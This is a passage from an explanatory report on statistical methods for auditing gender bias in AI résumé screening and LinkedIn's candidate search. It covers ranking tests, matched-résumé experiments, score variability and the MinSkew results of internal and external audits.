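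Neither method can show that one way of training models is better than another. Training usually begins from random numbers and presents the data in random order, so training the same way twice produces two different models. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) trained many models on several datasets and often found that the gap between groups' selection rates varied much more than accuracy did. Two runs with similar accuracy may therefore produce quite different shortlists.

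The bootstrap does not capture this variation because it resamples people and leaves the model unchanged. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech model six times, changing only the random seed. For the group of speakers that the model served worst, the spread of results across the six runs was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap range from a single run. The factor may well be different for résumé scoring, but this result is a reason not to rely on the bootstrap alone.

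This affects the FairCVdb comparisons, because Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys retrained each selected model once and evaluated it once on the test profiles. That protects against choosing the model that happens to do best on the test, but it doesn't show how many women another training run would have shortlisted. If the number of women varied between runs with a standard deviation of five, ten runs of each method would be enough to estimate the difference between their averages to within about four or five women, and so to distinguish a true average of 41 from one of 48.

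Nine embedding models make 36 possible pairs, so a report that tests all of them needs the same corrections as before. Someone who cares about only one pair, such as the current model and its proposed replacement, can avoid the corrections by naming that pair in advance.

### Testing every cut of the ranking

A single test at k = 100 cannot detect a list that has enough women but places them all at the bottom, where a recruiter may never see them. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA*IR*, therefore test the top of the list at every length from 1 to k. In one of their examples, a search for "economist" on XING, a job platform used mainly in German-speaking countries, women made up 27% of the top 40 results but only 10% of the top 10.

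The method takes a minimum share of women, p, and a significance level, α, the accepted probability of rejecting a fair ranking. For each list length, it uses the binomial distribution to find the smallest number of women that chance could reasonably explain. With p at 50% and α at 0.1, a list may begin with three men, which happens by chance 12.5% of the time, but not with four, which happens 6.3% of the time. The minimum is one woman in the top 4, two in the top 7, three in the top 9 and four in the top 12.

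A fair ranking can fail such a test at any length, so using a significance level of 0.1 at each one would reject more than 10% of fair rankings. Zehlike and colleagues calculate the lower significance level that brings the overall rate back to 10%. For k = 100 and p = 50%, it is 0.0207. The test then requires the first woman by place 6 instead of place 4, and 40 women in the full list instead of 44.

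If the 100 tests were independent, the level would have to be about 0.001. It can be 20 times higher because the tests overlap heavily. The top 51 contains everyone in the top 50, so a ranking that passes at one length will probably pass at the next.

Unlike Geyik and colleagues' count of shortfalls, the test allows for chance. With a 30% benchmark, the corrected significance level is 0.0220, and the first woman must appear by place 11. Of the three earlier arrangements of 25 women and 75 men, the one with all the women in places 76 to 100 fails at place 11. The one with a woman in every fourth place passes at all lengths. The one with the women first also passes, because the test only detects under-representation.

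Cartier van Dissel and colleagues replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric one. They find the corrected level by simulation, because the overlap between tests makes it hard to calculate directly. They shuffle the pool many times and record each random ranking's smallest p-value across all lengths. The corrected level is the value that 10% of these smallest p-values are at or below. The proportion of them at or below the real ranking's smallest p-value is a p-value for the whole ranking.

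They tried both distributions on rankings of university students by their grades. In one cohort, women were over-represented through most of the ranking, and men took almost all of the last places. The hypergeometric version rejected this ranking, with a p-value of 1.7%, but the binomial version did not. The difference matters most when an employer ranks everyone in a small pool. For a top 100 from several thousand people, either version works.

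Testing every length makes the test at each length less sensitive. A list with 42 women spread evenly through the ranking would fail a single test at k = 100 and α = 0.1, but it passes at that length under the corrected level. The single test is more sensitive if recruiters read the whole list, while testing every length is more useful if they might stop partway.

### When the same résumé gets different scores

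All these calculations assume that a model gives the same résumé the same score each time, but many current systems do not. In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International posted ten identical vacancies on each of two recruitment platforms and applied to each vacancy with the same CV. The group's *Humanless Resources?* reports that one platform, Talenteria, gave a legal officer's CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The other, Manatal, gave a technologist's CV written by ChatGPT scores of both 55% and 78%.

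Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a test of whether small differences between the vacancies could explain the variation in scores. The testers submitted the same CV ten times to a single vacancy, and Talenteria's scores still varied. They also set a rule to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the identical legal applications scored below 6 and should have been rejected, while others went through to the interview stage.

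In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that scores may vary somewhat and pointed out that human reviewers can also disagree about the same CV. It said it had since moved to newer OpenAI models and more specific scoring criteria. The company also releases a new version about once a month, so an audit of its scores could soon be out of date.

Other tests suggest that stability depends heavily on the model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) scored identical résumés repeatedly and measured the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their average. This ranged from almost 0% for some models to 29.5% for one model on an underqualified candidate.

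To measure the effect on shortlists, Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 CVs seven times with each of four models and ranked them in pools of 41 to 65. For each pool, they took the five candidates with the highest average scores and checked how many were missing from the top five in a single run. On average, 29.6% were missing with GPT-6 Luna and 18.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol, partly because these models often gave tied scores. The figures were 2.9% for JEV, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, and zero for Laya, a similar model.

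Random changes like these need not favour either gender, but they make any one list less informative. Suppose the pool is evenly split between men and women, and a second run gives 30 of the 100 places to different people, regardless of gender. The number of women would typically change by about four. An auditor who ran each of two models once could easily mistake a change of that size for a difference between the models.

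Variation between repeated scores of the same résumé can also be a source of bias. If it is greater for men than for women, a short list will tend to include more men, as happens whenever men's scores are more spread out. Checking for this difference requires scoring every résumé several times.

An auditor who scores each résumé several times should use the scores the way the employer would. If the employer scores each résumé once, any of the runs could have decided who was seen, so the auditor should report the number of women in each run's shortlist. Averaging the scores first would understate how much the employer's shortlist can vary from run to run. If the employer averages seven runs, the auditor should do the same.

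Changes in hardware or number format can also alter results, even for a model that repeats its scores exactly on one machine. Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor list the acceptable set-ups, groups and tests before scoring begins, then score everyone at least twice under each set-up, or a larger, fixed number of times if the scores do not repeat. They also recommend recording the full range of results separately from the sampling uncertainty. With the thresholds they had set in advance, a new set-up changed a pass or fail verdict only where the sampling range already included the pass mark.

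## What do tests with matched résumés show about shortlists?

When a top 100 has too few women for chance to explain, the model may be penalising women, or the women in the pool may have weaker qualifications for the job. Matched résumés separate these explanations because they describe the same qualifications and differ only in a signal of gender, such as the name. A consistent difference in how a model ranks them must therefore come from that signal.

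### How the test works

The method comes from correspondence studies, in which economists send employers fictitious applications that differ only in what the name suggests about the applicant, then compare how many get a reply. To test a résumé-scoring model, an auditor takes three steps:

1. Write two versions of each résumé, for example one with a woman's name and one with a man's.
2. Score both versions against the same vacancy.
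3. Rank each version among other candidates and record whether it makes the top k.

Candidates who make the shortlist under one name but not the other show whether gender matters, unlike those who make it under both names or neither. Suppose 30 candidates make the list only as men and 10 make it only as women. If the name had no effect, each of these 40 candidates would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. This calculation is known as McNemar's test.

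Matched résumés also avoid most of the argument about benchmarks. Both versions describe the same person with the same qualifications, so they should make the shortlist equally often, whatever share of the pool is women. The auditor therefore doesn't need labels of who is qualified.

Matching the content also limits what the test can find. Real résumés from women and men differ in more than the name, but matched résumés have the same career gaps, part-time years and writing style. If a model marks down everyone with a two-year gap, both versions' scores fall equally and the test finds no difference. Women would still lose more shortlist places in a real pool where more women than men had such gaps.

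Keita and colleagues point out that a name may suggest education, income or citizenship as well as gender, and that "Mrs." also reveals marital status. Using many names for each gender reduces the risk that a result depends on what a few of them suggest.

### An early test with names

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe a study they published in 2024. They gave 554 résumés the surname Williams and first names typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men, using 20 first names for each group. Three embedding models scored the résumés by their similarity to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. The shortlist for each job was the top 10% of résumés.

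With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for gender. Men's names had a significantly higher selection rate in 14 tests (51.9%) and women's names in 3 (11.1%), while the other 10 (37%) showed no significant difference. These figures measure how often each gender had an advantage, but not how many places it gained.

An audit that combined all the names would have missed that the overall result was reversed among Black candidates. Women's names had the advantage in two-thirds of those tests, men's names in only 14.8%, and neither in 18.5%.

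Each pool mixed résumés with women's and men's names, so they competed for the same places. Each job's shortlist had at least 160 entries, which implies a pool of at least 1,600. Twenty résumés under 80 names each would produce a pool of that size. In such a pool, a résumé that fits the job very well may make the list under every name and one that fits badly may miss it under every name, so the name decides the outcome only for résumés near the cutoff.

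All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is stronger evidence that name bias can affect a shortlist than of how current models behave.

### Hobbies and activities in anonymised résumés

Many employers remove names before scoring. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested whether the remaining details can affect the outcome. The researchers wrote one neutral résumé for each of 100 Singaporean job descriptions, then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They made five versions for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups. For example, a man's version might mention building custom PCs and a woman's might mention baking pastries.

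Eighteen language models scored the résumés, and every version that tied for the highest score counted as part of the shortlist for that job. The researchers ranked the eight groups by how often each reached the top score. In all four ethnic groups, men ranked an average of 0.79 to 1.15 places above women.

These places rank eight groups, not individual candidates. A drop of one place can reflect a small or a large difference in how often a group reached the top score. Ethnicity accounted for most of the order. The gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points, so the average gap between women and men of the same ethnicity cannot be larger than that.

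This definition of a shortlist is also unusually strict, because it excludes a version that scores even one point below the maximum. When the models gave a score without a reason, the average group reached the maximum in about 30% of jobs, although all the versions had the same qualifications. A top 100 from a varied pool would include many people below the maximum, and a one-point difference would affect only those near the cut.

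The men's advantage was less consistent when the same models compared two résumés at a time. A model chose between the neutral résumé and a version with added details, or declared a tie. Men's versions did better than women's among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but worse among Indian and Malay candidates. The qualifications and added details were the same as before, so changing the task alone reversed the gender result for two of the four groups.

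Some of the added details may also look relevant to the job. A robotics club could count in favour of a software engineer, whatever the person's gender. To check this for ethnicity, the researchers repeated the direct comparisons with résumés that differed only in the languages listed, and still found differences. They had no equivalent check for gender, because the gender signal came from the activities and hobbies.

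Some evidence suggests that fit with the job mattered. In the direct comparisons, Chinese men did best of the eight groups in 15 of the 18 models for occupations with a roughly even gender mix, but in only four models for occupations dominated by women. The models may have favoured hobbies that seemed useful for the job or applied stereotypes about who does it.

### Grammatical gender and the top 10

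Malt, a French platform for freelancers, has produced a test that measures how often the male and female versions of the same profile both reach the top of a ranking. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 4,019 synthetic freelancer profiles and 200 project descriptions. For 669 of the profiles, the researchers made a version of the other gender by changing pronouns, grammatical endings and gendered job titles.

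They ranked both versions of each person separately against the same competitors, who kept their original profiles. For each person and project, they recorded whether each version reached the top 10, then calculated:

overlap = cases where both versions reach the top 10 / cases where at least one does

An overlap of 1 means that changing the gender never moved anyone into or out of the top 10. All 11 embedding models scored 1.00 in English and Dutch. Overlap was much lower in languages that mark gender more heavily, as the scores for these five models show.

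| Model | Overlap, French | Overlap, Spanish | Overlap, German | Direction, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (small) | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.93 |
| E5 (base) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 | −0.99 |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 | −0.82 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.22 |

The direction figure ranges from −1 (every change in rank favours the masculine version) to 1 (every change favours the feminine version). With E5 (base), the masculine version of a French profile almost always ranked higher. With the large Arctic model, about a quarter of the French profiles that reached the top 10 did so in only one of their two versions, but neither gender had a clear advantage across the whole ranking. A model like this can rank individuals arbitrarily without reducing women's overall share.

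These results do not show how many women would be in the top 10. The overlap does not show which version dropped out, and the direction figure covers all ranks, including changes hundreds of places below the top 10. Jouanneau and colleagues considered an odds ratio for the top k but did not select it. Reporting how many people reached the top 10 only as women and how many only as men would fill this gap.

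The perfect scores in English also come from a narrow test. The two versions differed by only a few pronouns, and the profiles were not designed to test names. The researchers say their versions do not cover career gaps or broader occupational stereotypes, and that good results should not be taken as evidence that a model is fair.

### Average gaps in recent language models

Other studies from 2026 measured average decisions or scores instead of shortlists, and most of the language models they tested slightly favoured women. In the largest study, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real US entry-level vacancies and asked 13 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name suggested a woman or a man.

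Ten of the 12 models released since the start of 2024 returned a yes for women more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. Seven of those ten gaps were smaller than one point. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 points.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* found a similar preference in Japan. Five models scored 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 women's and 12 men's names, on a scale from 1 to 10. The versions with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. Four of the models significantly favoured women, and the fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant preference.

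Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no significant difference. Removing the name eliminated almost the entire gap, as expected, because the two versions of the résumé were then identical. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a marker replaced the name.

### What it takes to turn a gap into a shortlist share

As with any small shift in scores, the effect of a 0.162-point gap on a shortlist depends on how widely candidates' scores vary. The relevant figure is:

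standardised gap = average score gap / standard deviation of scores between candidates for the same job

In the Japanese study, the standard deviation of the women's overall scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.68 across models. Dividing the gap of 0.162 by these values gives a standardised gap of roughly 0.10 to 0.13. If the scores were normally distributed, the top 100 from 2,400 women and 2,400 men would contain 56 to 58 women, because a small gap has a larger effect at the top of a ranking.

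The study also reports an effect size of 0.219, which would give 63 women. Using it here would be a mistake because it is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the differences between matched versions, about 0.74. It therefore measures how consistently a woman's version scores higher rather than how far apart the candidates' scores are.

Even the range of 56 to 58 is only an illustration. The published standard deviations combine résumés assessed for four roles. Scores for a single vacancy may vary less, and the same gap would then affect more places on the shortlist. The models also gave whole-number scores, so many candidates would tie at the shortlist cutoff.

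Yes-or-no answers need a further assumption, because they do not show how strongly a model preferred each candidate. One approach is to suppose that the model gives everyone a hidden, normally distributed score and says yes above a certain threshold. The standardised gap is then:

Φ⁻¹(yes rate for women) − Φ⁻¹(yes rate for men)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The table applies this formula to three of the models Gao and colleagues tested, again for a shortlist of the top 100 from an evenly split pool of 4,800.

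| Model | Overall yes rate | Gap in yes rates | Standardised gap | Women in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 5.80 points for women | 0.18 for women | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 1.85 points for women | 0.05 for women | 53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 1.92 points for men | 0.12 for men | 43 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo have gaps of almost the same size in percentage points, but the implied effect on the shortlist is more than twice as large for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for nearly every candidate, so few candidates were close to its threshold, and moving its yes rate by two points would take a larger change in scores.

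These figures hold only if the name has the same effect at every level of the ranking. The 13 models returned a yes for between 25% and 91% of candidates, while a shortlist of 100 from 4,800 includes only the top 2%. A model might treat women and men alike among its top candidates and favour one gender among average ones, or the reverse. The calculation also ignores differences between vacancies, some of which may have received many more yes answers than others.

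Researchers could avoid most of these assumptions by publishing the score of every résumé version for every vacancy. Anyone could then build shortlists from the data and count the women directly.

### Why the results disagree

Studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when it selected candidates to interview. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, the same model acted as a recruiter and estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for men. Both results could be correct, since a model might select more women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them. A salary estimate is therefore weak evidence about who would be shortlisted.

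The tests also differed in how they signaled gender. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, while the salary experiment also changed titles, pronouns and descriptions. It described one candidate as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager" in the female version, and as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead" in the male version.

To separate these influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with the other gender's descriptions. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a man's name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the total gap, and the descriptions for the rest. Much of the men's advantage therefore came from wording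 that an employer might consider relevant to the job.

The same distinction may explain why men did better in the Singaporean scoring test, which signalled gender through activities and hobbies instead of names. The same model can favor both women's names and typically male activities, and these effects might partly cancel out on a real résumé.

Results can change with the setting even when both studies use names to signal gender. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gender gap on the US vacancies but clearly favoured women in the Japanese study. The studies differed in language, jobs, résumé format and the form of the answer, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered.

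The type of model may matter too. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, embedding models more often favoured men, and many of the embedding models that Malt tested favoured masculine forms in French, Spanish and German. The recent models that favoured women were chatbots, which developers train further after an initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. Gao and colleagues suggest that this later training moved the models away from a preference for men, but they did not test the explanation and had only one model from before 2024 for comparison.

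An employer can't safely assume that any of these results applies to its own system. The most informative test uses the employer's own model, instructions and vacancies, and produces shortlists of the same length as those its recruiters see.

### The ManpowerGroup audit

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, August 2026), by a team mainly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describes a method for running such tests automatically. The team used language models to write neutral résumés and then add personal characteristics. Their example has 100 candidates for each of five jobs. Each candidate has a neutral résumé and nine variants that change some combination of gender, age, distance from work, languages and disability. Two of the nine variants also pair a woman's name with a North African origin.

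An embedding model scored the résumés by their similarity to the job description, and the researchers calculated nine measures.

| Measure | Results for the nine variants | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.0013 to +0.0074 | within 0.02 |
| Average change in rank, divided by 10 | 0.430 to 0.533 | 0.50 or less |
| Share of candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | 1.6% to 3.2% | 5% or less |
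| Share of the neutral top 10 who stay in it | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.80 or more |
| That share divided by the neutral version's own | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.80 or more |
| Share of suitable candidates in the top 15 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.80 or more |
| Ranking quality in the top 15 | 0.780 to 0.844 | 0.80 or more |
| Change in suitable candidates' chance of making the top 15 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.10 or less |
| The larger of that change and the change for unsuitable candidates | 0 to 0.04 | 0.10 or less |

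The audit made 90 checks, counting the neutral version. Of these, 86 passed, four were borderline and none failed outright. The researchers emphasise that the audit is a worked example of their method and does not describe any deployed system.

In the variant for older women with a disability, candidates moved an average of 5.3 places out of 100, slightly above the rank-stability limit of five. In the other eight variants, including those for men, they moved an average of at least 4.3 places. Some of this movement may have occurred because a language model reworded each résumé when it added the personal details. Ranking a second set of reworded neutral résumés would show how much candidates move when only the wording changes.

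The other three borderline results concerned ranking quality, which is higher when a model puts suitable candidates near the top. One was for the neutral version itself, which scored 0.786, so it cannot be evidence of bias. The other two variants scored 0.793 and 0.780, close to the neutral result.

In the audit, every variant with a woman also changes at least two other characteristics, so the effect of gender alone is unknown.

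Some of the pass marks also allow more change than they appear to. Each shortlist holds ten of the 100 candidates, so if 5% of all candidates enter or leave it, an average of 2.5 people drop out and 2.5 replace them. A quarter of the shortlist could therefore change without exceeding the 5% limit.

### Why women and men need to be in the same pool

A more serious problem is that the audit ranks résumés only within each variant. It compares neutral résumés only with other neutral résumés, for example. Yashwant and colleagues chose this arrangement so that any movement would reflect a change in relative position among otherwise similar candidates. The audit can show whether a characteristic affects some people more than others, but it would miss an effect that lowered everyone's score equally.

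Suppose a model subtracts 0.05 from every woman's score, and the top three of six candidates make the shortlist. Each candidate's résumé has a man's version and a woman's version with the same qualifications.

| Candidate | Score as a man | Score as a woman | First mixed pool | Second mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | Woman, 2nd | Man, 1st |
| B | 0.78 | 0.73 | Man, 1st | Woman, 3rd |
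| C | 0.76 | 0.71 | Woman, 4th | Man, 2nd |
| D | 0.74 | 0.69 | Man, 3rd | Woman, 5th |
| E | 0.72 | 0.67 | Woman, 6th | Man, 4th |
| F | 0.70 | 0.65 | Man, 5th | Woman, 6th |

A, B and C make the shortlist whether all six candidates are men or all six are women. Every score is lower when the candidates are women, but by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

The penalty shows up in the shortlist when women and men compete. In the first mixed pool, C is a woman and loses third place to D, a man with weaker qualifications. In the second pool, every candidate switches gender. Across both pools, two of the six women's versions make the shortlist, compared with four of the six men's, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.5. Without the penalty, three of each would make the shortlist.

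A uniform penalty would leave eight of the nine measures in the ManpowerGroup audit unchanged, because they depend only on ranks within each variant. Even the measure based on the four-fifths rule would not change. Each variant has ten places for 100 candidates, so its selection rate is always 10%, however harshly the model scores it.

Only the average change in score would be affected, and any change of up to 0.02 counts as a pass. Whether 0.02 is small enough depends on how close the candidates' scores are. Shkajoti found that a gap of 0.00475, also in similarity scores, was enough to give men every first place among closely matched CVs.

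The remedy is to put women's and men's versions in the same pool. If the model scores each résumé independently, the auditor can run each version through it once and combine the scores into as many mixed pools as needed. If the model compares several candidates in one request, the auditor has to run it again for each new pool, because its answer may depend on who else is in the pool.

For each pool, the auditor can choose at random which candidates appear as women. Gender is then unrelated to qualifications except by chance, so the hypergeometric range from the previous section applies. With 2,400 women's versions and 2,400 men's, a top 100 with fewer than 40 women would be strong evidence that the model responds to the gender signal. If an employer's applicants are usually 30% women, the auditor can give 30% of the candidates a woman's version instead.

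Audits of the same model can report different selection-rate ratios if their pools have different mixes of women and men. Suppose each of the six candidates in the example becomes a woman in turn while the other five remain men. As men, A, B and C make the list, but as women only A does, so the ratio is 0.33 instead of 0.5. The penalty is the same, but a woman loses more places when all her rivals are men than when some are women with the same penalty.

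## What have audits of LinkedIn's candidate search found?

An auditor can use matched résumés only if the system will accept invented candidates. LinkedIn makes that difficult, so outsiders have to count the real people its searches return. Recruiters search it for people with particular skills or job titles and see a ranked list, with 25 people per page. LinkedIn's engineers reported in 2019 that women and men appeared in these lists in almost exactly the expected proportions. University researchers who later ran their own searches found too few women near the top.

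### How LinkedIn's re-ranking works

LinkedIn's system retrieves everyone who matches the recruiter's search terms and uses women's share of this group as the benchmark. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches as qualified, so they regard a list that meets the benchmark as roughly satisfying equality of opportunity. That depends on how well the search terms identify qualified people. The count leaves out women who could do the job but describe their work under another title, and it includes weak candidates who have the right keywords.

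The scores that the system then gives candidates may favour men. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), LinkedIn found that its matching algorithms referred more men than women for open roles. The algorithms ranked people partly on how likely they were to apply or answer a recruiter, and men often pursued new jobs more aggressively than women.

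To correct the order, LinkedIn chose a method called DetGreedy, short for "deterministic greedy". It fills the list one place at a time:

1. Multiply each gender's benchmark share by the number of places up to and including this one, and round down. This is the gender's minimum.
2. If one gender has fewer people than its minimum, add its highest-scoring remaining candidate.
3. Otherwise, add the highest-scoring remaining candidate of either gender.

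The method also sets a maximum for each group, but with only two groups the minimums already enforce it.

Suppose ten people match a search. The six men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.78, and the four women score 0.86, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60. The benchmark is 40% women.

| Place | Minimum women | Minimum men | Best remaining woman | Best remaining man | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.95 | Man, on score |
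| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.93 | Man, on score |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.90 | Woman, to meet the minimum |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Man, on score |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Woman, to meet the minimum |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 | Man, on score |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Man, on score |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.78 | Woman, to meet the minimum |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.78 | Man, on score |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.60 | None left | Woman, to meet the minimum |

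Ranking by score alone would put four men and one woman in the first five places. Re-ranking puts three men and two women there, which matches the benchmark, and moves the man who scored 0.88 from fourth place to sixth. If women had the higher scores, the same rules would move men up.

Geyik and colleagues prove that with two or three groups, no group falls below its minimum if it has enough candidates. For example, if women are 30% of the candidates retrieved, at least seven of the top 25 must be women.

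### The company's results

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of users of Recruiter, its main product for employers. A random half saw re-ranked lists, and the rest saw lists ordered by score.

| Measure | Order of score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which neither gender fell below its minimum | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew at 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

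A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had about 77% of the places its benchmark share would give it, and −0.011 means about 99%. If women were the worse-off gender with a benchmark of 30%, they would have about 23 places in the top 100 before re-ranking and almost 30 after it. These conversions assume natural logarithms. If the results use base 10, as the paper's mistaken worked example does, the figures would be 55% and 97.5%.

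The number of messages recruiters sent and the number that received a positive reply each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended re-ranking to all Recruiter users. This is good evidence that balancing the lists did not make them noticeably less useful to recruiters. It doesn't show whether more women heard from recruiters, because the paper does not break down the messages by gender.

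LinkedIn balanced the lists by the gender it had inferred for each member. If it measured them with the same labels, a method that keeps each gender within one place of its benchmark was bound to bring MinSkew close to zero. The improvement in MinSkew confirmed that the software worked as designed, but the test could not reveal errors in the labels.

### How outsiders audited the search

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) published the first independent audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI 2026. They worked without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. They used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month after a free trial, because the full Recruiter product requires an established company, a meeting with a sales representative and many thousands of dollars a year.

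Between December 2024 and May 2025, one audit collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, many of them repeated on five consecutive days. Forty were searches for plain job titles, such as "civil engineer", in the New York area, and for these the researchers recorded the top 200 candidates. The other 38 were meant to imitate a real recruiter's searches. A language model wrote detailed search terms from job advertisements, and the researchers adjusted the terms until each search returned few enough people to record the whole list.

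The full list serves as the benchmark. For the plain job titles, the researchers could see only the top 200 candidates, so they used two other benchmarks instead: the gender mix of those 200 and national employment statistics. The gaps were much larger with the national figures, but the pattern was similar. Women were underrepresented near the top for software developers and construction managers, and men were underrepresented there for human resources managers and interior designers.

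Behzad and colleagues also tried to create artificial profiles for a controlled test, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks prevented this. Their audit therefore shows who appeared near the top of the results, but not whether a candidate would have ranked differently if their gender had been different.

### Women's share of the first 25 places

In nearly every detailed search, women had a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. The gap was largest at the top and, in the researchers' charts, had almost disappeared by places 75 to 100. The researchers take this as a sign that LinkedIn probably still applies some form of gender-aware re-ranking.

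That inference is weak, because gaps shrink as more of the list is counted, even without re-ranking. One of the searches returned 111 people. If 33 of them were women and the order were random, women's share of the top 25 would typically differ from the benchmark by about 8 percentage points. In the top 100, which leaves out only 11 people, it would typically differ by 1.4 points.

The pattern in the published averages is also less clear-cut than in the charts. The table shows how far each gender's share fell below its benchmark, in percentage points.

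| Searches | Women, top 25 | Men, top 25 | Women, top 100 | Men, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed searches | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Plain job titles | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Random order, all searches | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Men and women can both fall short only if some places go to people counted as neither. These are probably candidates whose profiles or gender the researchers could not identify. They account for about 6% of the top 25 in the detailed searches.

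Random order is therefore a better comparison than a gap of zero. In the detailed searches, women's share of the top 25 was about two percentage points further below its benchmark than it would be in a random order, or half a person per list. By the top 100, women's disadvantage had disappeared in searches for plain job titles but not in detailed searches. Individual searches varied by about 9 points around the average, so a two-point difference is weak evidence. The direction of the gaps is more persuasive, because chance would leave women short at the top in only about half of the searches.

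### Testing LinkedIn's figure of −0.011

Behzad and colleagues also tested whether average MinSkew could still be the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported. They used 328 results from 72 searches and allowed for differences between searches and between days.

| Length of list | Average MinSkew | 95% range | Worse-off gender's share, relative to its benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.418 to −0.302 | 70% |
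| 50 | −0.278 | −0.338 to −0.217 | 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | −0.309 to −0.185 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.273 to −0.152 | 81% |

At every length, the difference from −0.011 was far too large to be due to chance. The lists these researchers saw did not meet the standard LinkedIn had announced.

This does not mean that the ranking was worse than one that ignored gender. MinSkew is never above zero, and it falls when a list has either too many or too few women, so chance variation always makes the average more negative. In a random order of 150 women and 350 men, average MinSkew would be about −0.21 in the top 25 and −0.08 in the top 100. The audit's averages are lower than both, but some of its searches returned smaller shares of women, for which chance alone produces lower values. A fair test would shuffle each real list many times and calculate MinSkew each time. The researchers shuffled the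 lists but published the average skew for each gender rather than MinSkew.

Some skew is unavoidable because the number of women in a list must be a whole number. With a benchmark of 30%, a proportional top 25 would have 7.5 women. If it has seven, the skew for women is −0.07, and if it has eight, the skew for men is −0.03, so no order of the candidates could reach −0.011.

Behzad and colleagues correct for this by finding the smallest skew that a whole number of people could produce and subtracting its size from the size of the observed skew. If the top 25 had five women, women's skew would be −0.41. The smallest possible skew is +0.065, with eight women, so the corrected value is about −0.34. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, women's skew near the top remained well below −0.011 after the correction. The correction removes the effect of rounding but not the effect of chance,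 which is much larger.

### Missing profiles

A Recruiter Lite account shows full profiles only for people within three steps of its owner's network, which the researchers estimate at 4.5 million people. Everyone else appears as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member". The top 200 results for "carpenter" included 125 of these anonymous profiles, while the top 200 for "software developer" included none.

Hidden profiles, like candidates of unrecorded gender, leave a range of possible values for both the list and the benchmark. If 15% of a search's results are hidden, the range for the benchmark is 15 percentage points wide. The researchers therefore excluded searches with more than 15% hidden profiles from most of their analysis, and used only searches with about 1% or fewer for the most detailed comparison.

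This made the benchmark more accurate but narrowed the range of jobs. The eight searches added for their complete data were all for software, artificial intelligence or digital design roles, and results for these jobs may not hold for nurses or sales managers. A recruiter with a different network could also see different people for the same search.

### Inferring gender from first names

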